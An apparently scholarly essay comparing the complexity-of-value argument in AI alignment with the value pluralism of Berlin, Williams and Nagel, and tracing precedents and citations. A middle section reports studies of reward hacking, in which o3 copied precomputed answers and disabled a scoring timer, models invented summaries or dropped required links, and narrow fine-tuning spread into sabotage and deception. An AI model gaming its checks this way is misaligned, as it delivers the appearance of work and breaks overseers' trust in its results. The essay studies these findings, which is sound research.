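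Pluralism is not enough for the theorem either. The people who always swap a gram of diamond for one proof have two basic values, but they lose nothing if an AI maximises an objective that leaves out diamonds. Compactness fails here, because one could keep replacing diamonds with proofs forever without making the world impossible or any worse.

Pluralism does make an omission more likely. A hedonist who forgets about schools may still have written "pleasure" in the objective, and a sufficiently capable AI could work out that schools produce it. If learning is good in its own right and is left out, the AI can't work out from the other goods on the list that it should provide learning. Berlin also thought that some great goods exclude others. The constraint in the model has a similar effect, although it comes from limited resources rather than the nature of the goods.

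But none of the four claims that Berlin, Williams and Nagel made implies that an agent pursuing only good things can leave everyone worse off than if it had done nothing, or that this becomes more likely as the agent becomes more capable. A judge who chooses justice over mercy knows about the mercy she is giving up and can stop when the loss gets too great, whereas the AI in the theorem doesn't weigh the river against the parks.

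A pluralist might also object that the theorem gives every state a single number and so assumes that people can rank them all. Nagel would deny this, but he could still keep part of the result by using many utility functions at once, as Wang suggests. Suppose any weight for the river from 0.1 to 1 is reasonable, and the town starts with 3 of everything. When the river has fallen to minus 36, the town is better off than at the start at a weight of 0.1, where the value has risen from 5.5 to 8.4, but far worse off at a weight of 1, so the two states are incomparable. When the river reaches minus 288, the value is 1.2 at the lowest weight and minus 258 at the highest, and the town is worse off than at the start at every reasonable weight.

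## Whether learning values from data answers the specification problem

The town's AI ruined the river because the person who wrote its objective forgot one thing. An AI that had learned what residents care about from their letters, complaints and votes would almost certainly have known about the river. Today's language models learn in roughly this way. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) describes the usual steps. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. Finally, people rate the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common.

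When a system learns values from data, nobody writes out a full goal, so the complexity thesis, which covers only goals written directly, doesn't count against this method. But developers no longer write goals directly, so the thesis is still important only if it has implications for systems that learn.

Yudkowsky thought that learning could fail too. Arbital warns that training examples may not settle every part of a complicated description. If everybody in the examples of happy lives is conscious, the examples can't show whether consciousness matters. Suppose a full description of what we value takes 1,000 bytes, and the examples settle all but 50 of them. Those 50 bytes are 400 bits, so 2^400 descriptions fit the examples equally well. The AI then ends up with whichever description its training method favours.

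### Learning what a face looks like

Katja Grace gave a reason to be more hopeful in her 2019 essay *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. Someone who tried to define a face in words might forget to mention nostrils. A system that learns from photographs also makes mistakes, but it is much less likely to leave out nostrils. Grace thinks the values Yudkowsky warns could be left out, such as consciousness, are like the nostrils. She expects a system that had learned about human flourishing from many situations to get it slightly wrong rather than miss a major part. She also suspects that a hundred people who spent a hundred years describing it by hand might get quite close.

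Her analogy partly answers the worry about examples. A learner that only imitates its examples will include consciousness, because all of them have it, even if it hasn't learned that consciousness matters. Not having learned this becomes dangerous when an AI looks for something better than the examples.

One reader of Grace's essay replied that any maximiser would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. Suppose a face recogniser mistakenly scores one image in a million, each a meaningless pattern, higher than any real face. Someone who shows it a hundred random images has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a pattern. A program that searches a billion images for the highest score will find about a thousand of these patterns and choose one. Recognising a face, or drawing a typical one, is therefore much easier than safely searching for the most facelike image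 possible.

Grace's analogy shows that machines can learn something too intricate for anyone to write down, which removes one obstacle. How much this matters depends on how hard the AI searches and, more importantly in Grace's view, whether anyone can stop it. If an AI took over the world abruptly, its mistakes might be permanent, but if AI systems gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting them. She compared such systems to corporations and political processes, which already pursue aims that differ from most people's, while law and social pressure restrain them. Whether correction would be fast enough is, as she says, an empirical question, and it matters as much to a hedonist as to a pluralist like Berlin.

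### What a model knows and what it pursues

Four years later, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could give sensible answers to many ethical questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should therefore think alignment is easier than they previously thought.

Barnett didn't accuse them of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, and he asked readers not to read his post that way. He was interested in a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. This requires more than understanding, since an AI that merely understood values might lie about them or stay silent, but it doesn't require the AI to care about them. GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good, and Barnett thought it was approaching the reliability of an average person, though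 he didn't claim that it cared about those outcomes.

Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to get. Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn our values, because writing them in by hand won't work.

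Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He wrote that the hard part was shaping what it prefers, and that complexity makes this harder because designers have to get something intricate into the AI's preferences rather than a single bit. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine.

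Barnett seems right that MIRI had worried about both problems, since Soares's broom does exactly what Mickey's objective specifies, and Yudkowsky seems right that solving one leaves the other unsolved. But Yudkowsky's reply makes the complexity thesis less central than it looked. Even if people wanted only diamonds, designers would still have to make an AI pursue them, and the AI's knowledge of what diamonds are wouldn't be enough.

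Other commenters argued about whether "ask GPT-4 what is good" counts as a short goal. One said that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Another replied that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model built into an AI could share everything the AI knows. That is a real advantage, but both instructions are meta solutions, which the complexity thesis never ruled out, and both work only if the AI acts on the answer.

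A more technical comment suggested that the complexity of our values matters relative to that of other goals the AI might acquire. Once an AI has a good model of the world, a goal can be short because it points to something already in the model. But a better model shortens the rival goals too. Suppose two goals fit the training equally well, and each extra bit halves the chance that the AI acquires a goal. If "do what people value" takes 30 bits and "do what gets high ratings" takes 20, the second is about a thousand (2^10) times as likely. If a better model shortens both by 15 bits, that ratio stays the same.

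Nobody knows the real numbers, and training may not favour short goals so consistently. Still, unlike the original, this version of the complexity claim applies to systems that learn. It is also further from pluralism, because knowing how many basic values there are doesn't help us judge whether it is easier to point to "high ratings" than to "what people value".

Yudkowsky added that he wouldn't want to put a model of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it concepts such as corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction, and he thought these were missing from the training data because humans don't have those values. A commenter objected that people do write about them. Whether or not the training data covers it, corrigibility is a goal for a machine whose makers may have made mistakes, and the lists of goods from Frankena, Ross and Griffin don't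 include allowing others to shut you down.

The distinction between knowing and caring is hard to test. One commenter asked Yudkowsky why he seemed to think that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them itself. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises well. Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's post, suggested that current models do care about our preferences, and that the question is whether powerful ones will do so robustly, meaning that they would have no competing aims, generalise correctly, and keep behaving well under much stronger optimisation. Researchers can at least look for failures of robustness.

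### Cheating that a model recognises

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such failures in several models, chiefly OpenAI's o3. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the system's timer. METR later found this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, in GPT-5.6 Sol.

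METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. So the model could recognise what the user wanted, at least when asked, but had done something else.

How often o3 cheated depended greatly on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a second set where the model could see the whole scoring function. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a LessWrong post, describes a RE-Bench task on which METR found almost constant cheating. The model has to speed up a training program while keeping the trained result nearly the same, but it can cheat by copying the existing result and skipping the training.

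Telling o3 not to cheat on this kind of task made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knows of only one case of a person cheating similarly on its tests, although people could earn money for a high score.

These results fit Yudkowsky's distinction well, but they don't prove that o3 wanted high scores and understood all along that it was cheating. It gave its answers afterwards, and on some other tasks it reliably said that its hacks were what the user intended. It may have treated the tests as a game in which clever tricks were allowed. METR also admits that its high-stakes version was contrived, which was probably obvious to the model. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, which tried four scenarios on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, found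 that small changes in the prompt had a large effect. If rewording a request can change a model's behavior that much, the model may not have a settled aim.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause of specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a customer service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often when the customer was angry. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and some models invented a summary for it. Every leading model they tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings.

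They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards high-scoring attempts, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular flaw, reduced cheating substantially but didn't end it.

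Learning values from data moves the specification problem from writing the goal to designing a score, and that score is still a proxy for the goal. A model can learn from text what people mean by an honest summary, but the developer still has to score its attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores well.

The values involved needn't be complex or plural, though. The instruction "Make this program faster without copying the answer" is short, and o3 seems to have understood it. These cases support the part of the alignment argument about what a system pursues, and they would be just as worrying if pleasure were the only good.

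### Training that spreads

Other experiments suggest that bad behaviour can spread beyond the task on which a model learned it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite work in which rewarding certain hacks led models to behave worse in other ways, including sabotaging code and deceiving people. In a related effect called *emergent misalignment*, a model that is fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow kind of material then misbehaves on unrelated questions.

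Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that this misbehaviour is broad but that a model's answers to some questions become much worse than its answers to others. They could partly predict which answers would worsen most from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training. They also found that the training changed this activity in similar ways for the material it used and for the unrelated questions. They varied the training schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but didn't find a strong example.

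This result is a problem for anyone who relies on learned good behaviour, since a small amount of bad training material can undo a lot of it. It also casts some doubt on the claim that normativity, meaning what ought to be, has no simple core. If a model's good conduct consisted of many unrelated habits, training it to give bad medical advice should not affect its financial advice. If the damage spreads, the model must be treating many kinds of bad conduct as alike.

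A defender of the claim can answer that the habits may share a style of writing rather than a value. Careless and malicious people write in recognisable ways about all sorts of things, and the training may push a model towards writing like them. Such a pattern would help the model recognise bad conduct it has met in human writing, but it might not help with a problem that nobody has written about. The damage is also uneven, which suggests that whatever the habits have in common doesn't cover everything.

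### Queloz on gaps in moral truth

Yudkowsky and METR were concerned with whether a model will act on what it knows about values, while Queloz asks whether it can learn enough about them. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a fairly simple web that lies don't fit into. If so, a model might be able to fill the gaps and correct the errors in its training data.

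Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a grid of nine squares contains a single cross. If you know that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. This kind of overlap also exposes errors. A detective can catch several witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because the story will probably conflict with something she has established.

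Queloz calls truths *systematic* when they fit together without contradiction and some support others. He thinks the conflicts that Berlin and Williams found between basic values give good reason to doubt that truths about value are systematic. He adds Nagel's observation that truths in science or history have to fit together because they describe a single world, while our beliefs about value aren't meant to describe one.

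Queloz accepts Williams's view that two conflicting obligations, unlike two conflicting beliefs about facts, can both be genuine. A model that removes such conflicts for the sake of consistency will therefore represent human values less accurately. And if its training data leave out something about value, the model may not be able to infer it from the rest. Queloz concludes that values will be harder for models to learn than facts, to the extent that the pluralists are right, though he allows that models may find other ways to get beyond their data.

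Ratings make the problem worse because they record which option people prefer, but not what is lost by choosing it. If people rate "stay with the cyclist" above "go to the concert", the rating doesn't record that Anna owes her brother an apology. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

Queloz considers the objection that science isn't a single system either. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes it as a patchwork of models, each suited to its own area. Queloz replies that the patches still describe one material world, and that ethics has nothing equivalent. However, a language model that learns what people value also describes part of the material world, namely what people think, say and do. Barnett asked only for a model that judges outcomes about as well as a person. Queloz's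 argument applies more directly to a model meant to discover moral truths nobody has yet expressed.

It also isn't clear that pluralism makes values unsystematic. "Justice favours the full sentence" and "mercy favours a shorter one" are consistent, and a model that has learned both can apply them to a new crime. It may be unable to infer which should take priority, but even that depends on the case. The people with no single correct rate of exchange between diamonds and proofs have incommensurable values, but a model could learn from a modest number of examples which rates they find reasonable, and could then classify new choices as easy or hard. Queloz treats the lack of system as a further pluralist claim, and he needs to, because it doesn't follow from the others.

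His reason for it is that our values come from many traditions that accidents of history have jumbled together, so it would be surprising if they formed a neat system. This makes some disorder likely, but a model can learn disorderly things if it has enough examples. Language models get the past tense of "go" right, though nobody could infer it from that of "walk". Disorder should cause most trouble with unfamiliar problems, where there are few examples to learn from.

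Some researchers have tried to represent conflicts between values directly. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that takes a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, generates a hundred considerations, and scores how relevant each one is. He thinks this can remind people of considerations they had overlooked. But Kaleido was trained on material written by GPT-4, so its scores mostly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration rather than how much that consideration should matter to the person deciding.

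Queloz thinks even a perfect model of relevance would not be enough. Suppose an adviser that has read all of Leila's letters tells her to take the job that leaves time for her family. She still has to decide whether to follow the advice, and in deciding she may discover what matters most to her. Queloz admits that people would have to make their own decisions even if moral truths formed a perfect system, but he thinks conflicts of value give them more to decide.

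Published criticism of Queloz has focused on this last point. Leuenberger argues in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that the personal nature of such decisions is a reason to prefer general advisers to ones fitted to a single user. Queloz replied in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) that both kinds are limited because moral truth is unsystematic. Leila's case gives Leuenberger some support, since an adviser trained on her old letters might persuade her to remain the person who wrote them, while a general one would leave more of the question to her.

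### Two reasons for one prediction

Arbital and Queloz both predict that a model which handles familiar moral questions well may fail on unfamiliar ones, and that this is less true of factual questions. The evidence so far doesn't test this prediction well. When o3 cheated, it could often describe what the user would have wanted, so its failure wasn't due to a gap in what it had learned about values. Queloz cites a study in which people judged GPT-4o's moral advice more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the ethicist who writes a New York Times column. But the model's training data probably included many problems like those that readers send to an advice column.

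The agreement supports the view that the complexity thesis restates pluralism. Queloz reached the prediction from Berlin, Williams and Nagel, and cites nothing by Yudkowsky. He also quotes a 1978 essay by Williams and the philosopher David Wiggins, who contrast science with moral philosophy. In science, they say, theorists hope to deduce everything from a few principles, whereas moral philosophy deals with a mixed set of human concerns, many of which conflict. They saw no reason to expect a hidden order beneath these concerns. Their contrast is close to the one Yudkowsky draws between factual reasoning and value.

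However, either argument can apply without the other. If Petra's rankings of baths, doughnuts and knowledge follow no pattern, a model that has seen a thousand of them can't predict the next. Arbital's reason then applies to her in full, even though satisfying her desires is the only basic value and Queloz's pluralist premises are false of her. Those premises are true of the people with diamonds and proofs, but a model can still learn their values easily.

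The arguments also lead to different advice. Yudkowsky treats a gap in what an AI has learned as a danger to remove, or to contain by making the AI accept correction. If Queloz is right, some gaps are decisions that a person has to make, and a model that filled them smoothly would be making those decisions in the person's place. Wiggins and Williams were warning philosophers not to impose a tidy theory on untidy concerns. Their essay gives a reason to expect such a theory to be wrong, but no reason to think that a machine that had learned nearly all of those concerns might do something terrible because it had missed a few.

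## Earlier warnings, and whom the alignment authors cited

Others had warned before Yudkowsky that a machine might do something terrible because its makers had left something out. His argument has three parts: an objective omits something people value, a system pursues that objective without limit, and great harm results. Apart from the omission, nobody has to be cruel, fanatical or wrong about how the world works. An earlier warning anticipates the whole argument only if it has all three parts.

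### Berlin on breaking eggs

In his 1988 New York Review of Books address, Berlin objected to the perfect society on philosophical grounds, then turned to what happens when people try to build one. He said that someone who believed he could make mankind happy for ever would think no sacrifice too great, and he attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao.

Suppose a revolutionary thinks his plan would make a billion people happy forever but would kill 500,000. Even if he gives it a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected number of people made happy is ten million, or twenty for each person killed. If somebody objects that this is still too many deaths, the revolutionary can add more future generations to the billion.

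The revolutionary pursues his goal without limit, and a machine could make the same calculation. But his goal isn't obviously incomplete. In Berlin's account, he wants people to be just, happy, creative and harmonious, and he counts the deaths as a loss worth accepting. His plan fails because the harmony he wants is impossible, so people go on breaking eggs while "the omelette remains invisible".

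Coercion also plays a large part in Berlin's account. The revolutionary thinks he knows the only path and others don't, so he can't let them choose and has to crush them if they resist. If he had the same goal but were less certain, he would probably do much less damage. The AI that ruined the town's river was right about the effects of dumping waste and didn't have to crush anybody.

Berlin comes closer to the alignment argument when he briefly considers a society in which everyone accepts the same goals. The only remaining problems, he says, would be about means, and technology could solve them all, but the moral and aesthetic imagination would fall silent. That society would have achieved all its goals but lost something it had not thought to include among them. Berlin doesn't develop the point, however, or suggest that the loss would grow as the technology improved.

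### Williams on what utilitarianism leaves out

In the best-known example from Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. A utilitarian thinks Jim should obviously accept. Williams thought that accepting was probably right but not obvious, because the utilitarian's reasoning ignores that Jim himself would be doing the killing.

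More generally, Williams complained that utilitarianism has no proper place for a person's own commitments, which makes its objective incomplete. It requires someone to abandon the work or the people he has built his life around whenever doing so would produce even a slightly better total, and there is no limit to how often this can happen.

But Williams had a different harm in mind. He thinks utilitarianism gets Jim's relation to his own actions wrong, even if Jim's choice leads to the best available result. In the alignment argument, the disaster is the result itself. With Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, one kind of objection could become the other, since the genie would enforce utilitarianism on everyone forever, but Williams was writing about how people should think.

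### Measures, targets and planned forests

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy, where a seemingly stable statistical relationship broke down when the authorities tried to use it. The measure is incomplete in that it only stands in for what the authorities want. But it can fail even if nobody pursues it without limit, and the usual result is a useless measure and a bad policy, far short of ruin.

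Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar point about social statistics in the 1970s. He thought the more officials used a number to make decisions, the more pressure there would be to corrupt it, and the more it would distort whatever it was meant to monitor. For example, police who want to report more solved burglaries can offer a captured burglar leniency if he confesses to a long list of them.

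That is cheating, but Campbell's warning also applies to honest people. Suppose an inspector judges a school only by its arithmetic results, and a conscientious head teacher moves two hours a week from music to arithmetic. Music suffers because it competes for the same hours and isn't measured. The same thing happens in the town's budget on a larger scale. The main difference is that the head teacher will stop long before she cancels lunch, because she cares about the children as well as the results.

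In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries valued a forest by the timber it would yield. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single kind of tree in straight rows. Villagers lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the foresters had left out of their calculations. The first planting grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the mixed forest that had kept the soil fertile was gone.

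The villagers' losses fit the alignment argument well, but the poor later harvests don't. The foresters wanted timber and eventually got less of it, so they failed by their own standard. More competent foresters would have kept the soil healthy. The alignment argument is most worrying when the optimiser makes no such mistake and its score keeps rising.

Scott thought the worst disasters of state planning happened only when a simplified view of the world was combined with excessive confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist.

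### Machines with the wrong purpose

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave all three parts of the argument in a 1960 article in *Science*. He wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it the purpose we really want. He imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

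Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for 200 pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. They hadn't mentioned their son in the wish, and nobody in the story hated him.

The other close precedent is the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1984 afterword to a story by Vernor Vinge, which the alignment writers Muehlhauser and Helm credit as an early discussion of their subject. Minsky warned that the wider the range of methods we leave to our servants, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. He also thought we deceive ourselves when we say we know what we want and just can't express it: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." He saw the ultimate risk in programs built to make themselves more and more powerful.

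Minsky doubted whether anyone's wishes are clear enough to write down, and he warned about powerful systems that act on them. Neither he nor Wiener claimed that there are several basic values.

| Writer | Does the objective leave something out? | Does anyone pursue it without limit? | What causes the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener (1960) | Yes | In effect, since nobody can stop the machine | The wrong purpose, pursued effectively |
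| Williams (1973) | Yes, a person's own commitments | Yes | The demand on the person, even if the result is good |
| Goodhart (1975) | Yes, the measure is a stand-in | No | A relationship that breaks down under pressure |
| Campbell (1970s) | Yes | No, but more pressure does more damage | Mostly cheating, partly neglect of what nobody measures |
| Minsky (1984) | Yes, because wishes are ambiguous | Yes, by self-improving programs | Misread goals and careless design |
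| Berlin (1988) | Not clearly | Yes | False belief in a final harmony, and coercion |
| Scott (1998) | Yes | Nearly, in the worst cases | Omission, error and coercion together |

Someone might object that the last column overstates the importance of zeal and coercion. A zealot won't stop, and he uses coercion to overcome obstacles, so perhaps Berlin's revolutionary is simply a human optimiser. This fairly describes Scott's worst planners. If they had unlimited power and a goal that omitted the villagers' firewood, the villagers would freeze whether or not the planners were angry with them.

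The objection works less well for Berlin. His revolutionary is killing people to achieve the final harmony, so he would have no reason to continue if he learned that it was impossible. An AI that maximises clinics, parks and schools can learn everything about the river and still have no reason to save it.

Wiener therefore anticipated more of the complexity-of-value thesis than Berlin did. His article described the basic mechanism nearly fifty years before Yudkowsky's first posts on the subject. But Wiener didn't claim that any short statement of our purposes would fail, or that a purpose could be almost right and still lose nearly everything. Nor did he work out the conditions under which an incomplete objective leads to unlimited loss, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later did in a theorem.

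### What the reference lists contain

Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, has nine references, most of them about AI. The only work of moral philosophy is Frankena's *Ethics*. The paper doesn't cite Berlin, Williams, Nagel, Moore or Ross. But it is only six pages long, and Yudkowsky cut it down from a longer one, so the references are a poor guide to what he had read.

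Much of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* was already familiar on LessWrong. When the paper was announced there, one commenter called it "Mostly stuff we've heard before". The commenter seems to have meant heard from Yudkowsky himself, who had developed his case in blog posts, where readers don't expect a full list of sources.

The absence of pluralists is more noticeable in Muehlhauser and Helm's paper, which cites more than 180 works, many of them by moral philosophers. It does not cite Berlin, Nagel or Frankena, and Williams appears only as co-editor of a book containing a paper by the utilitarian R. M. Hare. Moore is cited for his view that morality rests on properties outside nature, not for his view that several things are good.

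Muehlhauser and Helm also list Ross's theory among those they had no space to test. Ross held that we have several basic duties, each of which binds us unless a weightier one conflicts with it. For this theory they cite a 2006 paper on computing ethics and nothing by Ross. The goals they do test are pleasure, the absence of suffering, the satisfaction of desire, and sets of rules. A monist might propose any of the first three, so a pluralist would expect those three to fail.

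Much of Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence comes from psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few men noticed the swap, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people don't know their own desires well enough to specify them easily. Berlin didn't need such evidence, since he thought people with perfectly clear ideas would still face conflicts.

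They also hope that reflection will help where Berlin and Williams thought it often couldn't. They recommend extrapolating people's values, as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would, and say this may remove contradictions within each person's preferences and make the resulting values simpler. They suggest that everyone might have something like a hidden utility function in the part of the brain that plans ahead, and that choices look inconsistent because cruder, habit-based systems interfere.

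This makes it unlikely that the alignment authors took their view from Berlin or Williams without acknowledging it. They could have borrowed only part of the theory, but it would be odd to take the claim that values are many from writers mainly interested in conflicts that reflection can't remove, and then propose removing those conflicts by reflection.

### Independent arrival and uncredited use

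Berlin and Yudkowsky both thought that there are many values, but this doesn't show that one took the idea from the other, since they could have reached it independently. Stronger evidence of uncredited use would be an unusual example, phrase or error that appears in both writers' work and is hard to explain in any other way.

There is little evidence of this kind. The most distinctive idea the complexity thesis takes from moral philosophy is Frankena's list, and Arbital and the LessWrong Wiki credit him by name. The wiki's wording about irreducible values resembles the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, but it is the obvious way to make the point.

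The clearest unattributed phrase is "experience machine", which Yudkowsky uses in *Value is Fragile* without crediting Nozick. But the term is so well known that this looks more like an allusion than plagiarism. Muehlhauser and Helm do cite Nozick's book, with the page number.

These writers may have known of the pluralists even though they didn't name them. Berlin's 1988 address doesn't mention Nagel, Moore, Ross or Williams, though Williams had credited Berlin in print seven years earlier. Berlin surely knew who they all were, since he had spent most of his life among Oxford philosophers. People leave names out because they are short of space, think an idea is too widely shared to need a citation, or are tracing a different history.

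Yudkowsky said that he worked out his own views and looked for similar philosophers afterwards, which is some evidence that he reached the complexity-of-value thesis independently. However, he was talking about the nature of morality, not about how many basic values there are, and people don't always remember where their ideas came from. The 2011 reference doesn't show whether Frankena's list helped him reach the thesis or whether he reached it alone and then used the list to support it. Either way, Frankena had collected the list from other writers, so part of the older discussion of plural goods did enter the alignment argument, as Yudkowsky acknowledged.

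### Berlin and Nagel in the pluralistic alignment roadmap

More recent alignment researchers do cite Berlin and Nagel. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose a roadmap for making AI systems pluralistic. One of their reasons is that many modern societies regard accepting competing values as a value in itself. Here they cite Berlin, Tocqueville and Rawls among theorists who praised political pluralism. They cite Nagel, John Kekes and Joseph Raz for moral and value pluralism.

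This brief acknowledgement doesn't fit Nagel very well. The roadmap lists him among theorists who have "extolled the benefits" of pluralism, but he described the fragmentation of value as a difficulty that people have to live with. The phrase suits Berlin better, since he thought pluralism was a more humane ideal than the search for a final harmony.

Sorensen and colleagues focus mostly on differences between people. They say current training methods assume that a model should fit the average human preference, and so treat disagreement as noise. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer blunt advice and 40 prefer gentle advice. A model trained to please the average rater might always be blunt, whereas a distributionally pluralistic one would be blunt about 60 per cent of the time. They find signs, in their own experiments and in other work, that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching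 the spread of opinion.

The roadmap comes closer to the older debate in its discussion of benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Sorensen and colleagues call a benchmark monistic if it has one objective and pluralistic if it measures several separately. They use the term "commensurating function" for any rule that combines the separate scores into one number. Williams would have recognised the problem of finding such a rule. But someone can use a pluralistic benchmark without believing that there are several basic values, because a hedonist could ask for separate scores for intense pleasures and lasting ones.

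By 2024 alignment researchers were citing two of the philosophers whose claims the complexity thesis supposedly restates, but mainly to argue for serving people who disagree with one another. These citations are much too late to show where Yudkowsky's thesis came from.

### Coding the alignment literature

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, published in August 2026, examines more systematically what alignment researchers assume about values. The researchers chose four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four. They sorted the papers by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94.

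Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, including whether its theory of value was monist or pluralist, whether it defined values, whether it treated them as measurable, and whether it used utility maximisation. Most questions offered two opposed answers and a third option for unclear cases. The researchers discussed many of their disagreements but did not settle them all.

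They report that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Ninety per cent treated values as measurable, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 9 per cent based them on principles. Utility maximisation appeared, explicitly or implicitly, in 87 per cent. Only 3 per cent gave what the researchers call a "thick" description, one that places values in the lives of the people who hold them. Ninety-one per cent didn't specify which group of people held the values.

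Annotators agreed much less on the question about monism and pluralism. They agreed only 54 per cent of the time, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.218, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study reports average agreement of around 85 per cent across all questions, but the fifteen figures in its table average about 70. Any count of monist and pluralist papers based on the annotators' answers to this question would be unreliable.

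The definitions may be part of the problem. The study defines pluralism as the view that value has more than one dimension and that these dimensions cannot be reduced to one. This combines plurality with something close to incommensurability. Suppose a paper scores answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, then adds the scores. One annotator could reasonably call it pluralist because it has two dimensions, and another could call it monist because it reduces them to one.

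The same problem affects the study's conclusion that preference optimisation commits researchers to monism. Since a utility function doesn't imply a supervalue, the 87 per cent figure doesn't show that most of these papers are monist. The study also calls the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values "ultimately monistic" because people resolve conflicts between the values by ranking them, but someone who ranks honesty above comfort still has two values.

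The researchers have a stronger case when they say that people in the field seldom explain what they mean by values. A writer who never explains this has neither restated nor refuted Berlin's pluralism. According to one of the sampled papers, its approach doesn't require solving hard philosophical questions about human values, provided that researchers can align an AI well enough for it to do further alignment research safely.

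We can't use the sample to trace the origin of the complexity thesis, because it includes only papers that were published in 2016 or later and cite work on human feedback. The study's own references are another reason not to read much into a missing name. It criticises alignment researchers for neglecting the philosophy and social science of values, and discusses monism and pluralism at some length, but doesn't cite Berlin, Williams, Nagel or Yudkowsky.
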